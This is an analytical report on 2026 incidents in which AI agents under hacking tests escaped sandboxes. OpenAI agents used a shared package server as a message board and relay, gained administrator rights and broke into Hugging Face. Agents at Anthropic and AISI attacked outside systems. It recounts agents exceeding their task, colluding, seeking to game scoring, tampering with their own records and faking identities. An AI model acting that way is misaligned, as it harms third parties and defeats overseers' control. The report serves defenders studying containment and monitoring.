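A defender can lower p by using separate credentials for each system, and n by using firewall rules. Halving p to 1% lowers the probability of at least one success to 39.5%, and halving n to 25 lowers it to 39.7%, so the two measures help about equally in this example. An agent with three unrelated credentials has 150 chances instead of 50, which raises the probability to about 95%.

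The formula assumes that one system's answer reveals nothing about another's. Real systems often break this assumption, because administrators build many machines from one template, with the same accounts and passwords. If all 50 systems share one configuration, they all accept the credential or all refuse it. The agent then has, in effect, a single chance of 2%. Between these extremes, the systems might use five configurations, with ten machines on each:

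| How the 50 systems are configured | Chance that at least one accepts | Average number opened, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 63.6% | 1.6 |
| Five configurations, ten systems each | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| One shared configuration | 2% | 50 |

The agent opens an average of one system in every row (50 × 2% = 1), but the damage is distributed differently. Separate configurations make a small loss likely, while a shared configuration makes a total loss possible but rare. Firewall rules also have a different effect in the last row, where halving n halves the number of systems the agent can open but leaves its chance of success at 2%.

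The 2% in that row holds only if the credential is unrelated to the shared configuration. An agent usually finds credentials on or near its own machine. If an administrator built that machine from the same template as the other 50, a password stored on it will probably work on all of them, and p is close to 100%. A shared configuration is then the worst of the three arrangements. Firewall rules still help, because they limit how many of the matching systems the agent can reach. Nobody has measured how many of those systems are in another segment.

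## The OpenAI test agents that reached the internet, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill at OpenAI got out of sandboxes that had no direct internet access and reached the internet through a package server. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what the public knows about the route comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. On the same day, researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an inquiry into the agents' behaviour.

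### The test environment

OpenAI ran each agent's commands in its own container. Depending on the task, the agent might have a command line, a browser and a way to install packages. Separate controls determined what the container could connect to. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing through WebCache, a service that fetched web content under central restrictions.

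Agents got software packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI had chosen this arrangement partly for security and partly for reliability. Many containers logged in to the server with the same credential, and the server could connect to the internet to download packages. The layout was the same as in the four-system example, except that a great many sandboxes shared one package server.

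The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure their full ability. The agents ran on two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The METR and Redwood inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model.

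### From notes to internet access, April to June

On 20 April, during training and weeks before the July tests, an agent wrote a file of its own to the package server, the first case OpenAI has found. On 8 May, another agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After searching at length for a solution, the agent tried request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker can't send directly. The attempt failed but left a file on the package server.

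Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that another agent might have it. It left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared credential let them write files as well as read them, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this.

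Firewall rules between the sandboxes could not have stopped these exchanges, because two machines that are blocked from connecting to each other can still exchange information if both can leave data on a third. Read-only access would have made this harder, but agents later found that even a request to the server could leave a trace that others could read. A separate package server for each run would have closed the channel.

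By 26 May, agents had used request forgery, partly with information from the message board, to make the package server send requests to the internet on their behalf. OpenAI's list of events is inconsistent about how far they could reach at first. Its entry for 26 May describes access to arbitrary outside machines, but the list gives 4 June as the date of the first request to an arbitrary destination.

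Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training task misused WebCache, which they were allowed to use for browsing. They found six Hugging Face tokens that users had accidentally exposed, and used Hugging Face's hosting service to set up a small proxy. OpenAI has no evidence linking this incident to the July intrusion, but agents had already turned two permitted services into indirect paths by the end of May.

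### Administrator access and the rebuild

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym became administrators of the package server. An authentication flaw in how the server renewed tokens let an agent with the ordinary shared credential obtain an administrator's credential. Agents then created their own accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. This was lateral movement, since they now controlled a second system. They combined two ATT&CK methods: using a valid credential and exploiting a flaw in a reachable service.

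The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Investigators found the unauthorised account and the add-ons the next day, and OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. OpenAI had stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the route to the known flaw and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

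At first the repairs seemed to work, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server came back, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page. OpenAI explains in its summary of the incident that agents had again got the package server to send requests for them.

The repairs had removed a credential and blocked a known flaw, but the sandboxes could still connect to the package server, and the server could still connect to the internet. Containment still depended on the server's software having no other flaw that would let an agent through.

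The research model had also been in training while agents were using the old server as a message board and relay. Erasing the server's storage could not remove anything the model had learned from this. The evidence does not show how much of the July agents' behavior came from that training and how much they worked out on their own.

### An agent with control of its host

On 9 July, an agent gained root access (full administrator rights) on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package server.

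The second agent had escaped to its host, crossing one of the three boundaries described earlier, but this alone did not get it onto the internet. The outbound controls evidently worked even when the agent had administrator rights on that machine.

Other agents had reached the internet the day before, and OpenAI reports no case of root access on a host before 9 July. An agent therefore did not need to escape to the host to leave the network segment, and escaping was not enough on its own. A stronger container would have stopped the second agent's first step, but it would not have closed the route through the package server.

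### Where the agents got out

OpenAI's first public account described a different route. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had exploited a zero-day in the package server, then gained more rights and moved laterally until they "reached a node with Internet access" (a node is a machine in a cluster). A week later, OpenAI updated the post to attribute the internet access to the zero-day, without mentioning lateral movement. In the August report, OpenAI calls zero-day exploits in the package server the agents' "principal egress path", or main way out.

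The two accounts suggest different defences. In the August account, the agents sent their traffic through a server they were supposed to use. Even strict microsegmentation would have allowed that connection, because the agents needed it to get packages. If they had instead moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access, the main weakness would have been poor separation between machines, and the obvious remedy would have been finer segmentation.

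The August account is probably more accurate. OpenAI had investigated for five more weeks by then, and it fits the dated list of events, in which an agent reached the internet a day before any agent controlled a host. The word "principal" still allows for other routes.

As in the four-system example, the outbound rules of every service the sandbox could reach mattered as much as the sandbox's own. According to OpenAI, the package server's internet access was intended only for downloading and installing packages, but agents could make it send requests elsewhere. A firewall rule limiting the server to a few package sites would probably have blocked many of these requests, though not necessarily all, since some public package sites accept uploads from anyone. A server with a fixed collection of packages and no internet connection would have removed this path, but researchers would have had to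 add each new package by some other means.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident, but such tests are unlikely to reveal a zero-day in a supporting service.

### Attacks on OpenAI's own clusters

Agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems, most seriously on 19 July. OpenAI says these attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. The events of 19 July could not have, because the intrusion had ended on 13 July. But the earlier activity did help the later agents.

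On 13 July, agents exploited a flaw in how the package server processed one type of package. This let them run code on the server and steal the key it used to sign administrator tokens. They left key material in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found this material and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to replace the key, because anyone who had it could create new administrator credentials even if the earlier agents' accounts were deleted.

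That day, the agents also exploited a publicly known flaw in the kernel of a machine running the package server. They broke out of the server's container, gained root access on the machine and moved laterally from there. Updating the kernel promptly might have prevented this step, unlike the earlier ones that relied on zero-days.

By the end, agents had administrator rights on a Kubernetes cluster. They had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also had enough rights to create load balancers, which accept traffic from outside and pass it to internal machines. The ones they created potentially exposed a limited part of the test infrastructure to the internet.

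In an attempt that began on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted container image (a packaged copy of a program and its files) in the package server's storage with one of its own. Any machine that later fetched the trusted image could have received and run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

A graph of permitted connections does not show this danger. In the four-system example, the sandbox has no path to the database, but the database installs what the package server sends back. If an agent can change the server's contents, the direction of the arrow no longer protects the database. MITRE's advice on signed software for management systems applies here too.

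### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises that this was about six weeks before the July tests.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept it for another week.

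The outage of 4 July led to a proper investigation, but OpenAI's repairs dealt mainly with the compromised server. OpenAI says that its detection and response leaders did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. However, the responders on 27 June had already identified the board. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, criticises OpenAI for both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The second criticism fits the June alert better, because the tool had worked and the responders had understood much of what they saw.

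OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had regained internet access on 8 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about unusual requests linked to the package server's cloud identities finally exposed the agents. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between the alert and the shutdown, agents read the 956 stored secrets and gained root access on the server's host, and one solved its assigned task at 17:34.

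OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. It also assumes that whoever received the alert would have stopped the run, which did not happen on 27 June.

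### Unsolved tasks and the message board

The agents that gathered on the message board were mostly stuck. Before the incident, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

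This does not prove that unsolvable tasks caused the behaviour, because agents with harder tasks also work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the more reasoning they did. Either way, a test with many unsolvable tasks and generous time limits gives agents a reason to look around and the time to do it.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% cannot be solved through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, so a model could get credit for one of these tasks by finding the flag another way.

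One agent started the main message board of July after concluding that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents could see the names of folders it created on the package server, so it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. But they could share any credential or technique that one of them found, so a defender had to contend with the knowledge of the whole group.

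Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give several reasons. Of the 100 agents, 97 cited getting information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. None of the main reasons involved escaping human control for its own sake. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

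Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They kept going because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. An agent looking for one file may therefore continue after finding it if it expects someone to reject the result.

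Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. A defender therefore can't rely on one agent to report another.

### What outsiders could check

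The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received the contents of the main message board and the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that these cover well over 95% of the relevant messages and a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. The training incidents of May, the attacks of 19 July and OpenAI's own response were outside their remit. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal important to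 their conclusions.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. The researchers found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Some agents had also tampered with records of their own actions.

The inquiry is good evidence of how the agents cooperated and what reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence of the route they took through the network. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. The account of the package server rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation, for which it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI says that JFrog helped it reproduce the flaws, and that Hugging Face had independently found the package server's network name while investigating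 the intrusion.

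## The intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

Once OpenAI's agents had internet access, some of them broke into Hugging Face. The published accounts of this intrusion are the clearest public record of AI agents moving laterally in a company's working network. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its own report on the same days in August, and the accounts mostly agree.

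When only the first announcements were out, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it. Hugging Face's logs now corroborate much of it. But Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies for technical details of the route, so their inquiry does not independently confirm them.

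### What the 17,600 actions include

Hugging Face recovered logs from a sandbox at another company that the agents had used as a base, and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them. The replay that Hugging Face published with the timeline gives the exact count as 17,613. A detailed summary by an Italian technology company, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, breaks the total down by day:

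| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base and a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and moving between systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

On 11 July the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. At least 4,914 of the actions (28% of the total) came before the break-in, because the agents did not get anything out of Hugging Face's machines until 11 July. News reports often wrongly treat the total as the number of actions inside Hugging Face. The total is a minimum, because it includes only the actions investigators could recover. Hundreds of agents carried out the actions, although Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent.

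### Exposed credentials and a borrowed base

The agents' base was a testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. On the morning of 9 July, the agents took full control of the customer's container, but Modal's isolation kept them from getting further into its systems. The container let them run any program, whereas the internet access they already had, through OpenAI's package server, allowed only limited kinds of request. They also used an exposed credential to get into an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and stored files and stolen credentials there.

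The agents needed an account to upload to Hugging Face. Some tried to register, but OpenAI has found no case where this worked. Hugging Face also rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. On 10 July, an agent found access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. OpenAI's figure is probably more complete, since it could search its own systems, but one token with upload permission would have been enough.

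This step is one of the stolen-token methods, and it was possible because valid tokens were publicly visible. Hugging Face could have scanned public datasets for tokens and cancelled any it found, and tokens that expire quickly would have been less useful to the agents. Neither measure would have kept out a human attacker for long, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account, so the company had to assume that any uploaded dataset might be malicious.

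### From a dataset to 41 workers

Hugging Face automatically processes user-uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. Programs called workers do this, each in its own pod on a production cluster, which runs the live service. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return files from its own machine. According to noze, Hugging Face checked data sources against an approved list, but the check covered only remote addresses, not files on the worker itself. The returned files included credentials for production systems, which the agents obtained without running any code on the worker.

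At about 16:00, an agent exploited a second flaw in the same process to make a worker run a command. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. The workers did the same job and accepted the same kind of upload, so this count does not mean that the agents crossed 41 boundaries.

Both steps exploited flaws in a reachable service. Hugging Face has since closed the routes that let a dataset run code. A more general control would be to process uploads in a sandbox with no production credentials or connection to internal systems. An agent that exploited an unknown flaw might then find little of use.

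A script on each compromised worker checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and posted the results there. As with the notes on OpenAI's package server, sender and receiver never had to connect directly. Blocking the workers' outbound access would have been difficult, because workers that process Hugging Face datasets have to be able to reach them. According to noze, where Hugging Face did block outbound traffic, the agents relayed it through an open proxy on Hugging Face's own platform.

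### From a worker to its node

Cloud providers run a metadata service that gives each rented machine temporary credentials. Hugging Face's workers could reach this service, so the agents obtained the credentials of the node that a worker ran on and used them to request further service-account tokens from the cluster. By 19:53, less than four hours after the first command, they had created a pod with access to its host's files and gained root access on the node, according to noze. They then ran programs on eleven nodes.

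MITRE would class this as an escape to the host. The published accounts attribute it to credentials and excessive permissions, not to a kernel flaw. After the incident, Hugging Face blocked pods from reaching the metadata service and tightened its rules on which pods a cluster accepts. Either measure would probably have stopped the agents at this step, or at least made them find another way.

One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, got much less from a similar position. It ran its code on a different worker and obtained the node's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that node and its pod. The cluster denied its requests for wider cluster information and stored secrets because the credentials did not permit them.

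Least privilege worked in that case, but it did not contain the intrusion, because other agents exchanged a node's credentials for tokens with more rights. To judge how dangerous a credential is, a defender has to know what other credentials its holder can get with it.

### One credential for many clusters

Late on 11 July, an agent used a worker's service account to read a credential belonging to the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. Noze puts the time at 22:43, while OpenAI puts it shortly before midnight. The agent then listed about 54 cluster destinations the system could connect to.

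The agent could see all 54 of these places but did not take over all of them. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, and says agents created pods in two connected clusters, one of which gave control of the underlying machine. In noze's account, the stolen credential gave full administrator rights on several clusters. Both accounts could be true if the agents had more rights than they used.

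The technique combined a valid credential with a management system and depended on two mistakes. A service account for previewing datasets could read a management credential, and the account behind that credential belonged to a group with unrestricted rights because of a setup error. Blocking the service account's access would have kept the credential from this agent, and restricting the management account's rights would have made the credential far less useful to anyone who stole it. CISA's red team had exploited a management server's key in much the same way.

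OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Since the first command ran at about 16:00, they must have had this access by about 05:00 on Sunday 12 July. Counted from the first leaked file, it took about a day, and counted from when an agent first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials, almost three days.

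The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. As with the package server's key at OpenAI, they could use it to create new tokens. An agent used one to download a private 731 MB file of test data from a user's account. Hugging Face could have kept the key in a separate service that signs tokens without revealing it.

### The VPN and the source code

The agents got onto Hugging Face's VPN before they had the cluster management credential. According to noze, they enrolled a compromised node at 21:23 on 11 July with a VPN key they had found. The next day they connected from the sandbox at Modal, using a key intended for automated software builds. This put a machine outside the company on its private network, where it could reach 181 devices. Neither noze nor OpenAI reports that the agents took control of those devices.

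The agents used a valid key to create a machine that was on two networks and that Hugging Face did not own. The key was stored where a compromised program could read it. The company could have required a person to approve new devices, or limited the build system's key to the few machines that builds need. Two-factor login, the remedy suggested after the Ukrainian attack, would not have helped much because the key belonged to an automated system.

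Hugging Face protected its source code with network restrictions and credentials. The agents used the VPN connection to get past the restrictions, and they had stolen the credentials they needed. They downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed one of them, submitted the change as a draft proposal, and triggered an automated build that ran their code and sent a signal to the outside.

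Noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code), but OpenAI reports a branch that was later deleted. Wijk and colleagues also report that an agent gave the proposal a misleadingly harmless description. OpenAI's account is more convincing, and the review may have covered only what remained after the deletion. The accounts agree that none of the agents' code reached released software.

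Many companies require a second person to approve a change before it becomes part of the main code. That rule protects the released software, but it doesn't protect the build system if builds run automatically on unapproved changes. Hugging Face could have closed this route by requiring approval before the build, or by limiting the stolen credential to reading code.

Despite this access, the agents took little customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its timeline. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test, and the only customer records they read concerned search queries. They also read an internal database, though network records rule out bulk copying, and they collected credentials for cloud accounts and the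 company's messaging platform. An intruder who wanted customer data might have done far more damage with the same access.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and says this system revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company cut off the remaining agents on Monday 13 July, and the last action in its logs is from 14:14 UTC that day. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates the containment to 16 July, but that is the date of the public announcement. Agents noted in their written reasoning on the 13th that their credentials had stopped working, which supports the earlier date.

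The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, from the first leaked file to the last action, which is well under the median time to detection in Mandiant's investigations. But the agents gained administrative access to several clusters more than a day before they were cut off. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A human attacker could have used the same weaknesses, but would have tried fewer paths and taken longer to replace the ones that failed.

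Hugging Face might have caught the agents sooner. Noze reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but that the signals' priority did not rise as it should have. Tech Trenches reports that the system connected the signals but did not alert the staff on call. Most of the activity took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. SANS points out that the agents' early probes were each too minor to trigger a response. It recommends planting fake credentials, since an agent that tries every credential it finds would reveal itself by using a fake one. The idea is promising, but nobody tested it in this incident.

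The attack had also weakened before Hugging Face intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but do not know which one. Hugging Face's response on 13 July is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have coped with the whole group.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it. Replacing only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

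OpenAI found two of Hugging Face's stolen credentials in the storage account that OpenAI's agents were using, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced both, and the match helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

### Answers or the scoring program

The companies and the outside researchers disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face infers that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

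The best argument for the researchers' view is that the agents could already calculate their flags and thought they only needed a way to make the flags look honestly earned. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, and if so, there was no legitimate solution to steal. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym. Those records might contain solutions, but they might also show how a scoring program treats an attempt.

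The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because most of the 100 agents whose reasons the researchers classified had both aims. The two aims were almost equally common.

At least one coordinating agent had another aim, which was to substitute easier programs for the ones the agents were supposed to attack in the test. This would have been possible if Hugging Face's systems also ran the test's programs, but the agents it sent to look found no such connection. The coordinating agent then seems to have lost interest in the intrusion.

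The agents' motive affects when a defender could expect them to stop. Agents looking only for solutions would have had little reason to continue after copying the private test files. Agents trying to understand a hidden scoring program could not know where a description of it might be, so every new system was worth searching. The agents were still working on Hugging Face's source code on 13 July, a day after downloading test files, which fits the researchers' explanation somewhat better. But there were hundreds of agents, and some may not have known what the others had already found.

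## Tests that reached outsiders without breaking a boundary

During 2026, agents taking other hacking tests also attacked people and companies unconnected to the tests. News reports often present these cases alongside OpenAI's, but OpenAI's agents had to defeat a working restriction to reach the internet. Agents tested at AISI and at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already had access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration gave the agents access in Anthropic's tests, while AISI granted it deliberately.

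### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents within a day. The review used an AI agent to search the records and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

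Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for traces such as public internet addresses picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

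In all four incidents, the agent's task was to break into an invented company's machine and retrieve a flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off.

| Model | Runs | Why it looked elsewhere | What it did to outsiders | How it ended |
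|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Gained administrator access to a system and read one person's details | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It could not get the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one | Copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
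| Mythos 5 | 1 | Its plan required publishing a software package | Published malicious code that ran on 15 systems, then entered a company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic considers Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying. A document in the exercise mentioned a package that the invented company's staff would install from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No such package existed, so the agent decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register, and many email providers required a phone number. At one point it tried to obtain money to pay for a number. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that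 ran it belonged to security companies that check new packages for malicious code. One system leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to enter its owner's live database. In July, however, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs had done the most serious damage, because the agent gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Once outside, the agents used ordinary methods, exploiting weak passwords, services that required no login, exposed credentials and well-known types of software flaw. The incidents are further evidence that agents can use the methods in ATT&CK against working systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

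These tests are much weaker evidence about containment. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, the agent's own container had a direct connection to the internet. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 got online through the machines they were supposed to attack, which had unrestricted internet access. This was an indirect path, in the sense used in the four-system example, and an administrator might not have found it by trying to open a website from the agent's container. But no firewall rule blocked the path, and the agents had been assigned to break into the target machines.

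### The open connection at AISI

AISI's incident took place in two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defences. AISI ran seven models through them, in 122 runs total, and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed on 28 July 2026 that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. An agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

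AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%.

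In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a public project on GitHub, then created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had left similar messages on their package server, but these were on a public website.

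AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases this depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. Its agents ran inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's other systems, so the tests do not show whether the virtual machines would have held. An agent that already has internet access has less reason to test its sandbox than one that lacks something it needs.

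### What belongs in a count of escapes

Less is public about two similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and Meta's statement is about a third party's test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model. In September, NBC News reported that Google had said its model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. That access is not enough to establish a breakout, since Anthropic's and AISI's agents also gained access to outside systems without breaking out, though a headline in The Indian Express called the Google case the "first known breakout by Google's AI".

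The Anthropic and AISI incidents are evidence of what an agent may do where there is no boundary, not of whether it can get through one that is in force. Counting them as escapes would overstate how often containment fails under attack and suggest the wrong remedy. Anthropic needed a rule blocking outbound access and a check that the rule worked from every machine the agent could reach. A stronger container or a repaired package server would have made no difference. AISI could have prevented its incident by deciding differently about internet access, without repairing anything. OpenAI, by contrast, had blocked direct outbound access, and its agents got around the block.

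### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic used resampling to test whether this belief explained its actions. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. In the longer replays, another model generated the computers' responses, so no real systems were at risk.

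Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each computer response from the incident by itself to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way about 1% of the time.

Adding stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as before. It stopped publishing by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

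Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it tend to continue what it was doing.

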